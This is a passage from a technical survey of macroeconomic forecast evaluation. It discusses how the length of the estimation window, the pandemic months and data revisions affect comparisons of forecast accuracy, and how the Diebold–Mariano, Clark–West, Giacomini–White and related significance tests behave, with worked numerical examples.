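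A simpler option is to fix the window before looking at any results. Inoue and colleagues cite studies of inflation and exchange rates that use ten years of data, and note that forecasters often choose a window arbitrarily or from experience. Following a convention limits the search, though the convention may reflect some hindsight. Averaging over a range of windows fixed in advance leaves the researcher even less to choose. If researchers try several windows, they should report all the results, and any significance test has to allow for the search.

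## How a fixed window affects comparisons across horizons and periods

Researchers usually use one window length for every model, horizon and period in a study. But 120 months of data contain much less information about twelve-month outcomes than about one-month outcomes, and a window length that provides representative data for the economy in 2019 may not do so in 2021. The choice of window length can therefore change which model forecasts best at a particular horizon or in a particular decade.

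### How much information a window contains at each horizon

With 120 months of data, a direct regression has 119 training pairs for one-month forecasts and 108 for twelve-month forecasts, because the newest twelve months of predictors have no outcome yet. Overlap between outcomes causes a larger loss of information. If the outcome is growth over the next twelve months, neighbouring outcomes share eleven months, so the 108 pairs contain about nine non-overlapping outcomes.

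The overlap reduces the precision of the estimated coefficient more when the predictor moves slowly. If the predictor changes unpredictably every month, the coefficient is about as precise as it would be with 108 independent outcomes. With a slow-moving predictor such as the unemployment rate, neighbouring pairs nearly repeat each other, so the precision is closer to what it would be with nine. Outcomes do not overlap when a researcher forecasts growth in a single month a year ahead.

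Researchers also define the window's length differently, either in months of data or in training pairs. In *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026) fix the window at 360 months, which gives them 356 training pairs at the one-month horizon and 345 at the twelve-month horizon. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026) fix it at 120 pairs in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, so their twelve-month regressions use 132 months of data.

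Having fewer pairs hurts large models more than small ones, because each extra coefficient adds estimation noise. With 108 independent pairs, this noise raises the mean squared error by about 1.9 percent for an AR(1), which has two coefficients, and 9.3 percent for a regression with ten. If the two models were otherwise equally accurate, the larger one's RMSFE would be 3.6 percent higher. With a 360-month window, the gap shrinks to 1.1 percent. Overlapping outcomes and slow-moving predictors widen this gap.

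### Inflation errors by window length

Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, measured the effect of window length on forecasts of yearly US consumer price inflation from 1988 to 2017. One of their models is an autoregression with several lags. Another assumes long memory, meaning that the influence of past values fades very slowly. It applies a fixed transformation, halfway between leaving the series unchanged and taking its monthly change, then fits an autoregression to the result. The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points, converted from the paper's mean squared errors, and the ratio of the autoregression's RMSFE to the long-memory model's.

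| Window, months | Autoregression, 1 month | Long memory, 1 month | Ratio | Autoregression, 6 months | Long memory, 6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.392 | 0.366 | 1.07 | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 120 | 0.327 | 0.322 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 180 | 0.324 | 0.321 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| 240 | 0.321 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 360 | 0.324 | 0.322 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
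| Expanding | 0.326 | 0.324 | 1.01 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.01 |

With a 60-month estimation window, the autoregression is 33 percent less accurate than the long-memory model six months ahead. With a 360-month window, the two are equally accurate. The window matters less one month ahead, where the gap never exceeds 7 percent. Hassler and Pohle make the six-month forecasts by applying a one-month model six times in a row, rather than directly, so errors in its coefficients build up with the horizon.

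They recommend windows of 120 to 240 months for inflation. The evidence against a 60-month window is strong, but at the six-month horizon the autoregression's error is also 7 percent higher with a 120-month window than with a 240-month one. Beyond 240 months the differences are small, and they are based on data from one country over one thirty-year period.

The same exercise shows how the window can change a ratio by changing the benchmark's error. Hassler and Pohle also forecast inflation with its average over the window. At six months, this benchmark's RMSFE is 2.26 with 60 months of data and 3.11 with 360, because the longer windows contain the high inflation of the 1970s for many years after 1988. The ratio of the long-memory model's RMSFE to the benchmark's falls from 0.59 to 0.41, mainly because the benchmark's error rises by 38 percent; the model's own error falls by only 6 percent.

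### How the verdict on inflation models changed with the period

In 1999, James Stock and Mark Watson found that many measures of production could help forecast inflation. As Agyekum and Obese recount, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed in 2001 that a simple random walk had forecast inflation at least as well as several Phillips curves from 1984 to 2000. Stock and Watson replied in 2007 that inflation had become harder for all kinds of models to forecast after the mid-1980s, because its persistent part had shrunk relative to its short-lived movements.

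The estimation window may have affected the comparison between the Phillips curve and the random walk. A fifteen-year window ending in 1985 consists mostly of the 1970s, so a Phillips curve estimated on it describes that decade, whereas the random walk does not depend on the window.

In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019) found a different result for a later period, forecasting monthly US inflation from 1990 to 2015. They used the January 2016 vintage of FRED-MD, with 122 series, four factors and four lags of everything, for a total of 508 predictors. The random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, was the most accurate method. Their machine-learning methods reduced mean squared error by up to 30 percent relative to simple benchmarks, equivalent to a reduction of about 16 percent in RMSFE.

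Medeiros and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier studies partly to the sample. Inflation was very persistent in the earlier data, which favours a random walk, whereas from 1990 it tended to return to a stable average. But the sample can't be the whole explanation, because autoregressions and factor models would then have done well too, and they did not. The random walk did better when the target was accumulated inflation, which is more persistent than monthly inflation, but machine learning forecasts were still more accurate.

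The random forest's gains were larger in recessions and uncertain times, especially during and after the recession of 2008. The period Atkeson and Ohanian studied contains only one short recession, so the gains might have been smaller there. Data revisions do not seem to explain the random forest's success, because the advantage of machine learning persisted in a real-time exercise covering 2001 to 2015.

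The study, published in a journal in 2021, has become a model for others, but its result does not hold everywhere. Leal, Molina and Zilberman applied similar methods to Chile in *Inflation Forecast in Chile with Machine Learning Methods* and found that an autoregression or the mean or median of past inflation was often the best forecast. Rankings also depend on the horizon. Agyekum and Obese judge the random walk competitive at short and medium horizons, but at twelve months it ranked seventh of their eight models in real time.

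### One comparison under rolling and expanding windows

Cubadda and colleagues follow the rolling-window design of the 2021 study, then repeat everything with an expanding window. Their method, Broken Adaptive Ridge (BAR), is a penalised regression that sets small coefficients to zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. They compare it with four other penalised regressions, including the lasso, which also shrinks large coefficients. All five methods forecast inflation in a single month, using 121 series from the June 2026 vintage of FRED-MD that start in January 1960.

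The rolling window has 360 months for forecasts from 1990 to 2000 and 492 months from 2001. A 360-month window ending in December 1989 and a 492-month window ending in December 2000 both start in January 1960, so they contain the same data as the expanding window. Even at the end of 2019, the rolling window has dropped only 19 of 60 years. The comparison is therefore a fairly mild test of the window, but some results still change a lot.

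The table gives RMSFE ratios to an AR(1) estimated on the same window as the model.

| Period | Months ahead | BAR, rolling | BAR, expanding | Lasso, rolling | Lasso, expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 1990–2019 | 12 | 1.02 | 1.37 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2020–2021 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2020–2021 | 6 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2022–2025 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
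| 2022–2025 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Before the pandemic, BAR ranks first at one month and last at twelve with both rolling and expanding windows. At twelve months, it is 2 percent less accurate than the AR(1) with a rolling window, which hardly matters, but 37 percent less accurate with an expanding window, which would rule it out for most purposes. Cubadda and colleagues write that the two schemes "yield identical conclusions" for this period, which is right about BAR's rank but wrong about the size of its twelve-month loss.

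The rise in BAR's ratio seems to come from a very small number of enormous misses. Dividing the ratio by the lasso's removes the AR(1) benchmark, and the result still rises from 1.01 to 1.37, so the benchmark is not the cause. BAR also did not get worse in general, because its ratio for mean absolute errors rises only from 1.02 to 1.07.

A rough calculation suggests that there may have been only one very large error. The period has 360 forecasts. If BAR otherwise matched the AR(1), a single error 18 times the AR(1)'s RMSFE would raise the RMSFE ratio to 1.37 and the ratio of absolute errors by about 0.06, close to the increase in the results. Such an error is plausible because BAR barely shrinks large coefficients, so a predictor that moves far outside its past range can produce an extreme forecast. Checking the individual forecasts would show whether this happened.

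The results for 2020 and 2021 are harder to interpret. At the one-month horizon, all five ratios fall when the window expands, which could mean that the models improved, that the AR(1) got worse, or both. If only the AR(1) had changed, every ratio would have fallen by the same percentage. The declines range from 10 percent for the lasso to 33 percent for SCAD, so the models' errors must have changed. The ratios alone can't show how much the AR(1) contributed, so researchers should also publish the RMSFEs.

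These two years contain only 24 forecasts, so a few months can determine which model does better. With the rolling window, BAR does worse than the AR(1) on squared errors, with a ratio of 1.10, but better on absolute errors, with a ratio of 0.97.

At the three-month horizon, all five methods have the same RMSFE ratio within each period and scheme, probably because the penalties removed almost every predictor and left five nearly identical forecasts. A change in the ratio, such as the rise from 1.05 to 1.08 in 2020 and 2021, is therefore not evidence that one penalised regression is better than another.

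### Plots of cumulative error differences

A single ratio for thirty years does not show when a model gained its advantage. Cubadda and colleagues therefore plot the running total of differences in squared errors,

C(t) = sum, up to month t, of (model's error² − AR(1)'s error²).

The line falls while the model is more accurate than the AR(1) and rises while it is less accurate. A steady slope means a steady advantage for one of them, a flat stretch means neither has an advantage, and a sudden step comes from one or two months. The slope at a given date matters more than the height, because the height includes the results from all earlier months. Some researchers reverse the subtraction, in which case a rising line favours the model.

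The end of the line is linked to the RMSFE ratio by

ratio² = 1 + C(T) / (sum of the AR(1)'s squared errors).

BAR's one-month ratio of 0.86 before the pandemic means that its line ends below zero by 26 percent of the AR(1)'s total squared error. A model could reach that point by being slightly better every month, or by being much better for ten years and no better afterwards. BAR's line falls markedly between 2000 and 2010, so much of its average advantage over thirty years comes from that decade.

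The window length also increased from 360 to 492 months in January 2001, near the start of that decline. The extra data probably did not produce BAR's gains, because the expanding window has no such jump and gives almost the same ratio, 0.87.

The plots also show each horizon separately. BAR's twelve-month line rises sharply in 2009, just after the financial crisis, and its six-month line does so during the pandemic. In both episodes BAR made sizeable gains at one month. An average across horizons or a ratio for the whole period would hide these patterns.

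### The pandemic inside the window

An extreme month shifts rolling-window estimates twice, when it enters the window and when it leaves. April 2020 stays in a 120-month window until the one ending in March 2030, and in a 360-month window until 2050.

Suppose monthly growth normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and each month's deviation is on average half the previous one, so the true slope is 0.5. Growth then falls 10 points below average in one month, rises 2 points above it in the next and returns to average. The estimated slope is the sum of the products of neighbouring deviations divided by the sum of the squares of the earlier ones. The pair −10 and 2 adds −20 to the sum of products and 100 to the sum of squares, while all the ordinary pairs in a 120-month window add only about 2.3 and 4.6.

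With a 120-month window, the estimated slope therefore drops from 0.5 to −0.16. It is −0.11 with 360 months of data and −0.03 with 780, so even a very long window does not prevent the drop. Ten years later, the slope in the 120-month window jumps to 0.27 when the −10 leaves the window and returns to 0.5 a month later.

The forecast horizon affects when a month's data enter the estimation window. In a direct twelve-month regression, April 2020 first enters as an outcome, paired with the predictors from April 2019. It enters as a predictor only in April 2021, when its own outcome is known. One-month forecasts made in the summer of 2020 therefore come from a model estimated on April's extreme predictors, while twelve-month forecasts made on the same dates do not.

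Carriero and colleagues use a short window for all their forecasts from 1969 to 2025. They forecast the series in the February 2026 vintage of FRED-MD with a factor model and a kernel method, which gives more weight to past months whose factors were similar to the current month's. The kernel method forecasts 92 percent of the series more accurately than the factor model one month ahead and 99 percent twelve months ahead. The gains are small, averaging 1 percent one month ahead. In quarterly data, with a window of 40 quarters, the average gain one quarter ahead is 5 percent.

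The short window may explain part of this. The benchmark factor model can use up to 20 factors and estimates their coefficients without shrinkage, which hurts its forecasts when the window is 120 months and hurts them more when it is 40 quarters. The kernel method shrinks its estimates automatically, so a longer window might reduce its lead over the factor model.

The kernel method wins for a similar share of series in each period, which supports Carriero and colleagues' conclusion that no single period drives their results, but the size of the gain varies. In quarterly data, the average gain one quarter ahead is 0.7 percent for 1969–1989, 1.2 percent for 1989–2009 and 6.7 percent for 2009–2025, the only period that contains the pandemic.

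Their scoring gives the pandemic unusual weight. They divide each error by the standard deviation of the series in the current window to compare different series. In the example above, a miss of 10 points in the extreme month counts as 50 standard deviations, and its square is 2,500 times that of an ordinary error. Once that month is in the 120-month window, the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.93, and the scaled square of an ordinary error falls to about 1/22 of its earlier value. Both models' errors are scaled the same way, but for a series like this the comparison depends mostly on that one month.

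One formula in the study also needs checking, because it includes the value to be forecast in the kernel method's training outcomes. This may be a notation error, since the description of the estimation sample excludes that value. If the program followed the formula, the kernel method, but not the factor model, would have look-ahead bias.

### Leaving 2020 out

Researchers can exclude the extreme months from the training data, the scores, or both. Excluding a month from training requires removing it both as an outcome and as a predictor. Giving April 2020 its own intercept removes its influence as an outcome, but the regression still uses April's extreme values as predictors for later months.

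A forecaster in the summer of 2020 could see that April was exceptional, so dropping it from later training data need not involve hindsight. The safest approach is to set a rule in advance, such as McCracken and Ng's limit of ten interquartile ranges, and apply it at every forecast origin. Deciding in 2026 which months to drop, after seeing which ones spoiled the forecasts, uses information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

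Excluding months from the scores has different effects at different horizons. The MACROCAST study left out forecasts for January to June 2020. At a twelve-month horizon, such a rule removes forecasts made in the first half of 2019, when nobody could have foreseen the pandemic, but keeps the forecasts made in April 2020 for April 2021, which start from the most extreme data in the sample. At a one-month horizon, it removes most of the forecasts that start from extreme data.

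Some researchers avoid distortion from the pandemic by ending their samples before it. Martin, Luati and colleagues (2025), in *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression*, use the August 2022 vintage but end their sample in December 2019. Their model adds links between groups of related series to a factor model. With a 480-month window, its RMSFE for monthly industrial production is about 2 percent lower than that of the factor model alone. This result does not show how the model performs now. Anyone using the same window today would have April 2020 in the estimation data until 2060.

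### When the relevant data are too old

US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9 percent in 2021, and almost no forecaster expected it. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Dalibor Stevanović traces the failure to estimation samples dominated by the stable decades after the mid-1980s. The usual worry is the opposite, that old data describe an economy that no longer exists.

Stevanović used a small model that forecasts inflation from its last value and the model's last forecast error. When estimated on the full sample up to December 2020, the model predicted inflation of about 3.5 percent for 2021. When estimated only on 1973 to 1980, the years of the oil shocks, it came much closer to actual inflation. Adding the model's forecast errors from 1978 and 1979 to its forecast gave 6.83 percent.

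A 360-month rolling window ending in December 2020 starts in 1991 and excludes all of these years, while a 492-month window includes only the last one. An expanding window from 1960 includes them all, but they make up only 13 percent of the data. Carriero and colleagues designed their kernel method to draw on similar conditions however long ago they occurred, but their 120-month window limits it to roughly the past ten years.

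Tests for structural breaks would not have helped either, since the change came after the forecast origin. A forecaster would have had to decide in December 2020 that the coming year would resemble the 1970s. Stevanović argues that disrupted supply chains, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy were signs that it would. A version of the model that picks similar periods by oil price growth supports this argument, because it relies less on the researcher's choice of years. But Stevanović chose the 1970s and the oil price knowing how 2021 had turned out, and the near match between 6.83 and 6.93 percent comes from a single year.

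## Testing whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance

A model can have the lower RMSFE by luck, even over ten years. Researchers therefore test whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would usually produce. Most use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It is easy to compute, but its standard form is unreliable for small samples, long horizons and nested models, all of which are common in macroeconomics.

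### The Diebold–Mariano test

For each period, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's. This loss difference, d, is positive when the model was more accurate. The null hypothesis, which is the claim under test, is that d averages zero in the long run. With P forecasts, the test statistic is

DM = √P × (average of d) / √(long-run variance of d).

If the null hypothesis is true and P is large, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time. A value outside that range is significant at the 5 percent level.

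The long-run variance is the variance of d plus twice its covariances with its own earlier values. The covariances matter because the same surprises affect overlapping forecasts. An unexpected recession, for example, causes errors in the twelve-month forecasts made in both January and February. Good forecasts at horizon h have related errors if their origins are less than h periods apart, so Diebold and Mariano include h − 1 covariances. They also assume that d is stationary and weakly dependent, so that values far apart in time are nearly unrelated, as *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) notes.

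Here is a complete test with eight forecasts at h = 2.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's squared error | 12 | 16 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Model's squared error | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss difference d | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

1. Average the differences: 24/8 = 3. The RMSFE ratio is √(6/9) = 0.82, which looks like a large gain.
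2. Subtract the average from each difference, which gives 3, 6, 1, −2, −5, −2, 1 and −2.
3. Average the squares of these deviations to get the variance: 84/8 = 10.5.
4. Multiply each deviation by the next one, add up the seven products and divide by eight to get the covariance: 38/8 = 4.75.
5. Calculate the long-run variance: 10.5 + 2 × 4.75 = 20.
6. Calculate the statistic: √8 × 3/√20 = 1.90.

The result just misses significance at the 5 percent level. A researcher who forgot the overlap would divide by √10.5 instead, get 2.62 and report a highly significant gain.

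Even 1.90 is too generous for eight forecasts. In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

and comparing the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal. In the example, the factor is 0.81 and the statistic falls to 1.54, far below the critical value of 2.36. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 17 percent of the time.

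The correction depends on the forecast horizon, h, and the number of forecasts. For h = 12, the factor is √(181.6/204) = 0.94 with 204 forecasts and √(39.2/60) = 0.81 with 60. The correction therefore reduces a statistic of 2.2 to 2.08 with 204 forecasts, which is still significant, and to 1.78 with 60, which is not.

### Critical values for small samples

Even with the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction, the researcher has to estimate the long-run variance from the same few forecasts. If d is correlated with its own values more than h − 1 periods earlier, the estimate omits some covariances. Including more of them makes the estimate noisier, and normal critical values do not account for that noise.

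Fixed-smoothing methods include many covariances and raise the critical value to match. In the version that Shin and Schor use as the default in ForeComp, the weights on the covariances decline in a straight line and reach zero at lag M, where M is 1.3√P rounded up. With b = M/P, the 5 percent critical value is

1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³.

Shin and Schor compare the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. With M = 9 and b = 0.225, the critical value is 2.64. The critical values in the table follow from the formula and the standard t tables.

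| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 |
| With Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 |
| Declining weights, few covariances, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| Declining weights, M = 9, fixed-smoothing critical value | 2.26 | 2.64 |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 |

The difference is significant in the first three tests but not in the last two. The third and fourth statistics are almost equal, so their results differ only because the critical values do. Shin and Schor recommend following the fixed-smoothing result in such cases. Even so, the survey's advantage is still significant at the 10 percent level with M = 6. The evidence is much firmer for unemployment four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, where the survey's advantage is significant at every M they tried.

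For the block test, the researcher divides the sample into blocks, averages d within each and applies an ordinary t-test to the block averages. This avoids estimating covariances. In the eight-forecast example, two blocks have averages of 5 and 1, which gives a statistic of 1.5. With two blocks the critical value is 12.7, so the test can detect only very consistent differences.

Shin and Schor also simulated two equally accurate forecasts, one always zero and the other a rolling average. A 5 percent test should find a difference in 5 percent of the simulations. The table shows how often each test found a difference with 75 forecasts.

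| Test | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| With Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Declining weights, M = 12, normal critical value | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Declining weights, M = 12, fixed-smoothing critical value | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

At twelve periods ahead, the original test gives three times as many false positives as it should, and the 1997 correction removes only about half of the excess. Adding covariances without changing the critical value increases false positives at short horizons.

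The fixed-smoothing test has this advantage without any loss of power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. After Shin and Schor adjusted every test to give exactly 5 percent false positives, it detected a real difference in one-period forecasts 12.7 percent of the time with 75 forecasts, compared with 8.6 percent for the original test. Both figures are very low because the difference was small in their design, where the rolling average's true RMSFE was 1.3 to 1.7 percent higher than that of the zero forecast. With 1,000 forecasts, the fixed-smoothing test detected the difference 81 percent of the time. Many published gains are of this size, so an insignificant result from 75 forecasts is very weak evidence that two models are equally accurate.

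### Comparing models or comparing forecasts

Suppose a series has a true average of 0.05 and a noise variance of 1. The benchmark always forecasts zero, and the model forecasts the average of the last 100 observations. If the model used the true average, its mean squared error would be 1, slightly lower than the benchmark's 1.0025. But estimating the average adds 1/100, which raises the model's mean squared error to 1.01 and makes its forecasts less accurate than the benchmark's.

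Each of these two comparisons has its own family of tests. In 1996, Kenneth West derived tests of whether two models would be equally accurate with their true coefficients, meaning the values that the estimates approach as the sample grows. Clark and McCracken extended this approach to nested models in a 1999 working paper, published in 2001. This approach suits an economist who wants to know whether unemployment contains any information about future inflation.

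Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead compare the forecasts as the researcher makes them, including estimation error. In the working paper, Giacomini and White (2003) argued that West's framework is not necessarily useful for deciding which method will forecast better in future. A central bank choosing a model for next month's forecast would normally want Giacomini and White's test.

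Their approach requires an estimation window whose length stays bounded, such as a rolling window of 120 months. Estimation error then stays the same size however many forecasts the researcher makes. With an expanding window, estimation error gradually disappears, so the method's accuracy approaches that of the model with its true coefficients. The choice of window therefore affects which null hypothesis the researcher can test, as well as how accurate the forecasts are.

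### Why nested models break the usual test

Many evaluations compare an AR(1) with the same AR(1) plus extra predictors. If the extra predictors are useless, their true coefficients are zero and the two models are identical. If the forecasts used the true coefficients, d would be zero in every period, its variance would be zero, and the statistic would be zero divided by zero. In practice the coefficients are estimated, so the average of d and its standard error both shrink towards zero as the sample grows, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution.

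Estimating coefficients that are really zero also adds noise to the larger model's forecasts. With ten useless predictors and a 120-month window, its mean squared error is about 10/120, or 8 percent, higher than the smaller model's. An RMSFE ratio of exactly 1 would therefore be evidence that the predictors contain useful information.

Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove the handicap by adjusting the larger model's squared errors. If g is the larger model's forecast minus the smaller model's, the adjusted difference is

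smaller model's error² − (larger model's error² − g²).

The adjusted difference simplifies to 2 × (smaller model's error) × g. If the extra predictors are useless, the smaller model's errors are unrelated to g and the adjusted difference averages zero. If they are useful, the larger model tends to forecast higher than the smaller one when the smaller one's forecast is too low, and the average is positive. The researcher divides the average by its standard error, as in the Diebold–Mariano test, and treats a value above 1.645 as significant at the 5 percent level. The test is one-sided because useful predictors can only make the average positive.

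The test can be significant even when the larger model forecasts less accurately. Suppose the ten predictors would lower the mean squared error by 0.04 if their coefficients were known, in units where the noise variance is 1. Estimating the coefficients adds 0.083, so the larger model's mean squared error is 0.043 higher than the smaller model's. The adjusted difference still averages 0.08, and with enough forecasts the test will be significant. Researchers should therefore report the RMSFE ratio next to the test and explain what each one measures.

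Special critical values are the main alternative. Clark and McCracken derived them for several tests of nested models, and McCracken later did so for the MSE-F statistic, which is P times the proportional difference in mean squared errors. These tests can be much more powerful than the usual one. *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) reports simulations with useful predictors, unrevised data and 40 forecasts. MSE-F detected the gain in accuracy 71 percent of the time, while the Diebold–Mariano statistic detected it 51 percent of the time with special critical values and 24 percent with normal ones.

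In other work, Clark and McCracken test whether nested models are equally accurate when used with estimated coefficients. They assume that the extra coefficients are just large enough for the added predictors to improve accuracy as much as the error in estimating those coefficients reduces it. They obtain critical values by bootstrap, which means resampling the data many times. The test doesn't require a bounded estimation window.

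Estimated factors make the problem harder because the predictors contain estimation error. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) adapts four tests to this case. In some of them, the researcher averages the two models' squared errors over different but partly overlapping stretches of the evaluation sample. The difference between the two averages then has some variance even if the models are identical.

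### Objections to the Giacomini–White approach

The Giacomini–White approach uses a bounded window, which keeps nested forecasts from ever becoming identical and so seems to avoid these problems. But McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, counters the claim that the test statistic is normal in large samples with an example where the null hypothesis is true, yet the statistic grows without limit.

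Estimating the model only once can produce this behaviour. Suppose a series has a true average of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1. On average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, a benchmark forecast of zero is as accurate as a forecast equal to the average of 100 observations. But if the average in the researcher's one sample is 0.3, every later forecast is 0.3, and the benchmark's expected mean squared error is lower by 0.03. After P forecasts the statistic is then about −0.05√P, which is only −0.5 after 100 forecasts but −5 after 10,000. A rolling window avoids this problem because new observations keep replacing the old ones.

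Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object to the null hypothesis itself. In its leading form, the hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal expected accuracy at every origin, given everything known at the time. The difference in squared errors for forecasts f₁ and f₂ of an outcome y is

(f₁ + f₂ − 2y)(f₁ − f₂).

The expected difference in squared error is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between the two forecasts. If one model forecasts 2 percent and the other 3, the outcome must be 2.5 percent on average. The hypothesis of equal expected accuracy requires this halfway condition to hold at every forecast origin. Chance errors in the coefficients move both forecasts, so the expected outcome would have to move with those errors. Zhu and Timmermann conclude that the hypothesis cannot hold when researchers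 estimate the coefficients.

A partial defence is that Giacomini and White allow the researcher to condition on less information. With no conditioning, the null hypothesis is only that the forecasts are equally accurate on average, which is possible with a rolling window. But the original one-step statistic leaves out all the covariances of d, which is valid only under the stronger, conditional hypothesis. In Zhu and Timmermann's simple example, with normal errors and a 120-month window, their formula gives the statistic a variance of about 0.51 instead of 1. A nominal 5 percent test would then give a false positive less than 1 percent of the time and miss many real differences.

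Skewed errors produce the opposite distortion. Zhu and Timmermann simulated outcomes with occasional large falls, using a window of 30 observations and 200 forecasts. The table shows how often a 5 percent test gave a false positive.

| Skewness of the outcomes | Giacomini–White | Diebold–Mariano with covariances | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 3.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| −6.2 | 10.3% | 10.6% | 4.6% |
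| −33 | 29.8% | 28.3% | 7.2% |

The block test is the most reliable, but it has little power. In Shin and Schor's simulations with 1,000 one-period forecasts, it detected a real difference 19 percent of the time with two blocks and 57 percent with five, compared with 81 percent for the fixed-smoothing test. Zhu and Timmermann did not include fixed-smoothing tests, so their results do not show how well those tests work when skewness is extreme. For a series with a collapse like that of April 2020, running both kinds of test is a sensible precaution.

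The objections therefore rule out the strongest null hypothesis and the simplest statistic, but researchers can still compare average accuracy with a rolling window. An expanding window is more difficult because the standard critical value of 1.96 can be too low. In another of Zhu and Timmermann's examples, the correct value is 2.70 when the first estimation sample is half of the data and 3.25 when it is a quarter. Using 1.96 gives false positives 16 and 20 percent of the time, respectively. These critical values apply only to that example.

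### How revisions change the tests

These methods were designed for data that are never revised. In a real-time exercise, researchers estimate coefficients mostly on revised figures, but they forecast from early figures and often score the forecasts against early figures too. In the 2007 draft of a paper published in 2009, Clark and McCracken work out how this affects the tests when models are linear and the estimation window expands.

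Least squares picks the coefficient that minimises squared errors in the estimation sample. If the real-time data behave in the same way, that coefficient is also close to the best one for forecasting, and small estimation errors barely change forecast accuracy. With noisy revisions, the two coefficients differ. In the earlier noise example, revised data give a coefficient of 0.8, but 0.64 is best for real-time forecasts. Around 0.64, an error of 0.05 in either direction raises the mean squared error by only 0.003. Around 0.8, an estimate that is 0.05 too high raises it by 0.023, and one that is 0.05 too low reduces it by 0.017. Chance errors in the coefficients then have a larger effect on measured accuracy, and they affect the variance of the average loss difference.

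For non-nested models, Clark and McCracken replace the usual long-run variance S with

S + 2[1 − ln(1 + π)/π] × C,

where π is the number of forecasts divided by the number of observations at the first origin. C depends on the relation between the real-time errors and the predictors. Its weight is 0.18 when π is 0.2 and 0.90 when π is 2, so the correction matters more when the evaluation sample is long relative to the first estimation sample.

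No correction is necessary if the revisions contain only news. With unrevised predictors, C is also zero in any of these cases:

- The revisions to the outcome are unrelated to the predictors.
- The researcher scores the forecasts against final figures.
- The researcher uses the same release of the outcome for estimation and scoring, as Koenig and colleagues recommend.

C can be negative. Clark and McCracken calculate a C of −0.28 for revisions of realistic size and 2.34 for exaggerated noise, while S is about 3.5 in both cases.

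The problem is worse for nested models. When the extra predictors are useless, S is zero, leaving only chance error in the coefficients as a source of variation. With noisy revisions, that error consistently raises or lowers the larger model's accuracy, and the usual statistics grow without limit in one direction or the other. In theory, a one-sided test would eventually lead researchers to conclude that useless predictors are useful half the time. Clark and McCracken correct this by calculating the standard error from the coefficient errors alone, which generally makes the statistic normally distributed again.

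Revisions can also hide a useful predictor. Suppose a predictor has a coefficient of 0.4 for revised output but only 0.2 for the first release. When forecasts are scored against first releases, a model that uses 0.4 is as far from the right coefficient as a model that omits the predictor, so the two are equally accurate. A test that finds no difference in accuracy would be correct, but it would not show that the predictor is unrelated to output.

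### Simulations and an application to inflation

The theoretical distortion is much larger than the one Clark and McCracken found with realistic revisions. The next table shows how often each test favoured the larger of two nested models at the 5 percent level, with 40 one-quarter forecasts. In the extreme case, revisions add one standard deviation to the outcome on average. The ranges cover two simulated economies with realistic revisions.

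| Test | Useless predictors, extreme revisions | Useless predictors, realistic revisions | Useful predictor, no revisions | Useful predictor, realistic revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE-F, special critical values | 24% | 7–11% | 71% | 27% |
| Diebold–Mariano, special critical values | 40% | 4–7% | 51% | 22% |
| Diebold–Mariano, normal critical values | 33% | 1–2% | 24% | 10% |
| Adjusted for revisions | 6% | 4–9% | 65% | 42% |

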